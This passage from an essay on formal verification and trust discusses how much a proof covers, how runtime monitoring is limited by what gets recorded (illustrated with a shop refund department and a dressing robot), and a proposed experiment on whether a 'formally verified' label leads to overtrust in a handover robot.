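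It is less clear how well this would work for such users, because Hickey is a specialist in formal methods who was reading certificates about Hickey's own project. Even a specialist needs to know how much a proof covers. In the processor design submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory elements (32%) came from sources that the proof checker had verified. Hickey discloses this, but a customer told only that the chip is "verified" would probably guess a higher share.

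### Checking while the system runs

Proofs also cover only what is in the model. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) argues that engineers can build provably correct models of a system that explains itself, but their models of its context remain idealised. *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that outsiders compare a system's behaviour with the model during operation, and works through the example of a shop's refund department.

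Staff at the shop can also be customers, but nobody may decide their own refund claim. The researchers had proved in earlier work that their model of the department follows this rule. The real department might break it, since an employee, Bob, could be given his own claim by mistake or take it on purpose. If the shop publishes a record of each step as it happens, a program can detect that Bob is both the customer and the decider, and that this matches no process in the model.

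Such a check depends on the record. The paper sorts mismatches by whether a process occurs in the world, in the record and in the model, and concludes that an observer can detect any violation of the rules. But one of its categories contains processes that happen without being recorded or modelled. For example, the observer would not detect Bob approving his refund in cash if he wrote nothing down.

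Similarly, if a dressing robot mistakes an empty sleeve for the person's arm, its log will show that it never lost track of the person. A runtime check of the log will find no violation, however good the formula is. Webster and colleagues relied on their robot's own sensors to check some of its speeds and distances, and they advise engineers to use independent sensors in real applications.

Some requirements also need rewriting before a program can check them during operation. For example, the refund department must eventually accept or reject every claim. No finite record can show that the department has broken this requirement, because a claim that has waited a year might still be decided tomorrow. The requirement needs a deadline, such as "within 30 days", just as "timely" had to become "within 30 seconds" for the dressing robot.

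Moreau and Mousavi, like Chance and colleagues, see runtime checks as necessary for systems that learn or adapt, because a proof from before the change may no longer apply. For dressing, Chakraborty and colleagues describe work by Rafiq and others that monitors the task as it happens and adjusts the robot's behaviour. This use is promising because pausing is usually safe when a garment snags. It is harder to know what a car should do at 110 km/h when a monitor detects impaired cameras. Runtime checks are therefore most useful where the system can reach a safe state in time, which engineers can try to prove in advance.

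### Does verification change anyone's trust?

Even if an engineer does all this well, people may not trust the system, as happened with the contact-tracing apps that experts approved and many citizens avoided. Or they may trust it too much, if they take "formally verified" to mean that nothing can go wrong. Neither the dressing study nor the handover study measured how its results would affect people's trust. The experiment on refusals doesn't settle the question either, because explaining one decision is different from making a claim about the whole system.

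An experiment could test this fairly cheaply with the handover robot. It would divide people into three groups and tell them different things before they watched or used the robot:

- nothing about verification;
- that engineers have formally verified the robot;
- that it succeeded in 88 of 100 handovers with trained volunteers, and that nobody has tested it with a person who wasn't ready.

Everyone would then estimate how many of the next 100 handovers to trained volunteers will succeed. The researchers could compare these estimates with 88. If people who heard only "formally verified" answered 98 on average, the label would have caused overtrust. If estimates varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups.

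The researchers should also ask how likely the robot is to keep hold of the object if the person looks away. In the formal model this probability was 1, but there is no good evidence for any particular number. If a description of the verification leaves people confident that the robot will keep hold, it has made their trust worse calibrated, even if their estimate for ordinary handovers is exactly 88.
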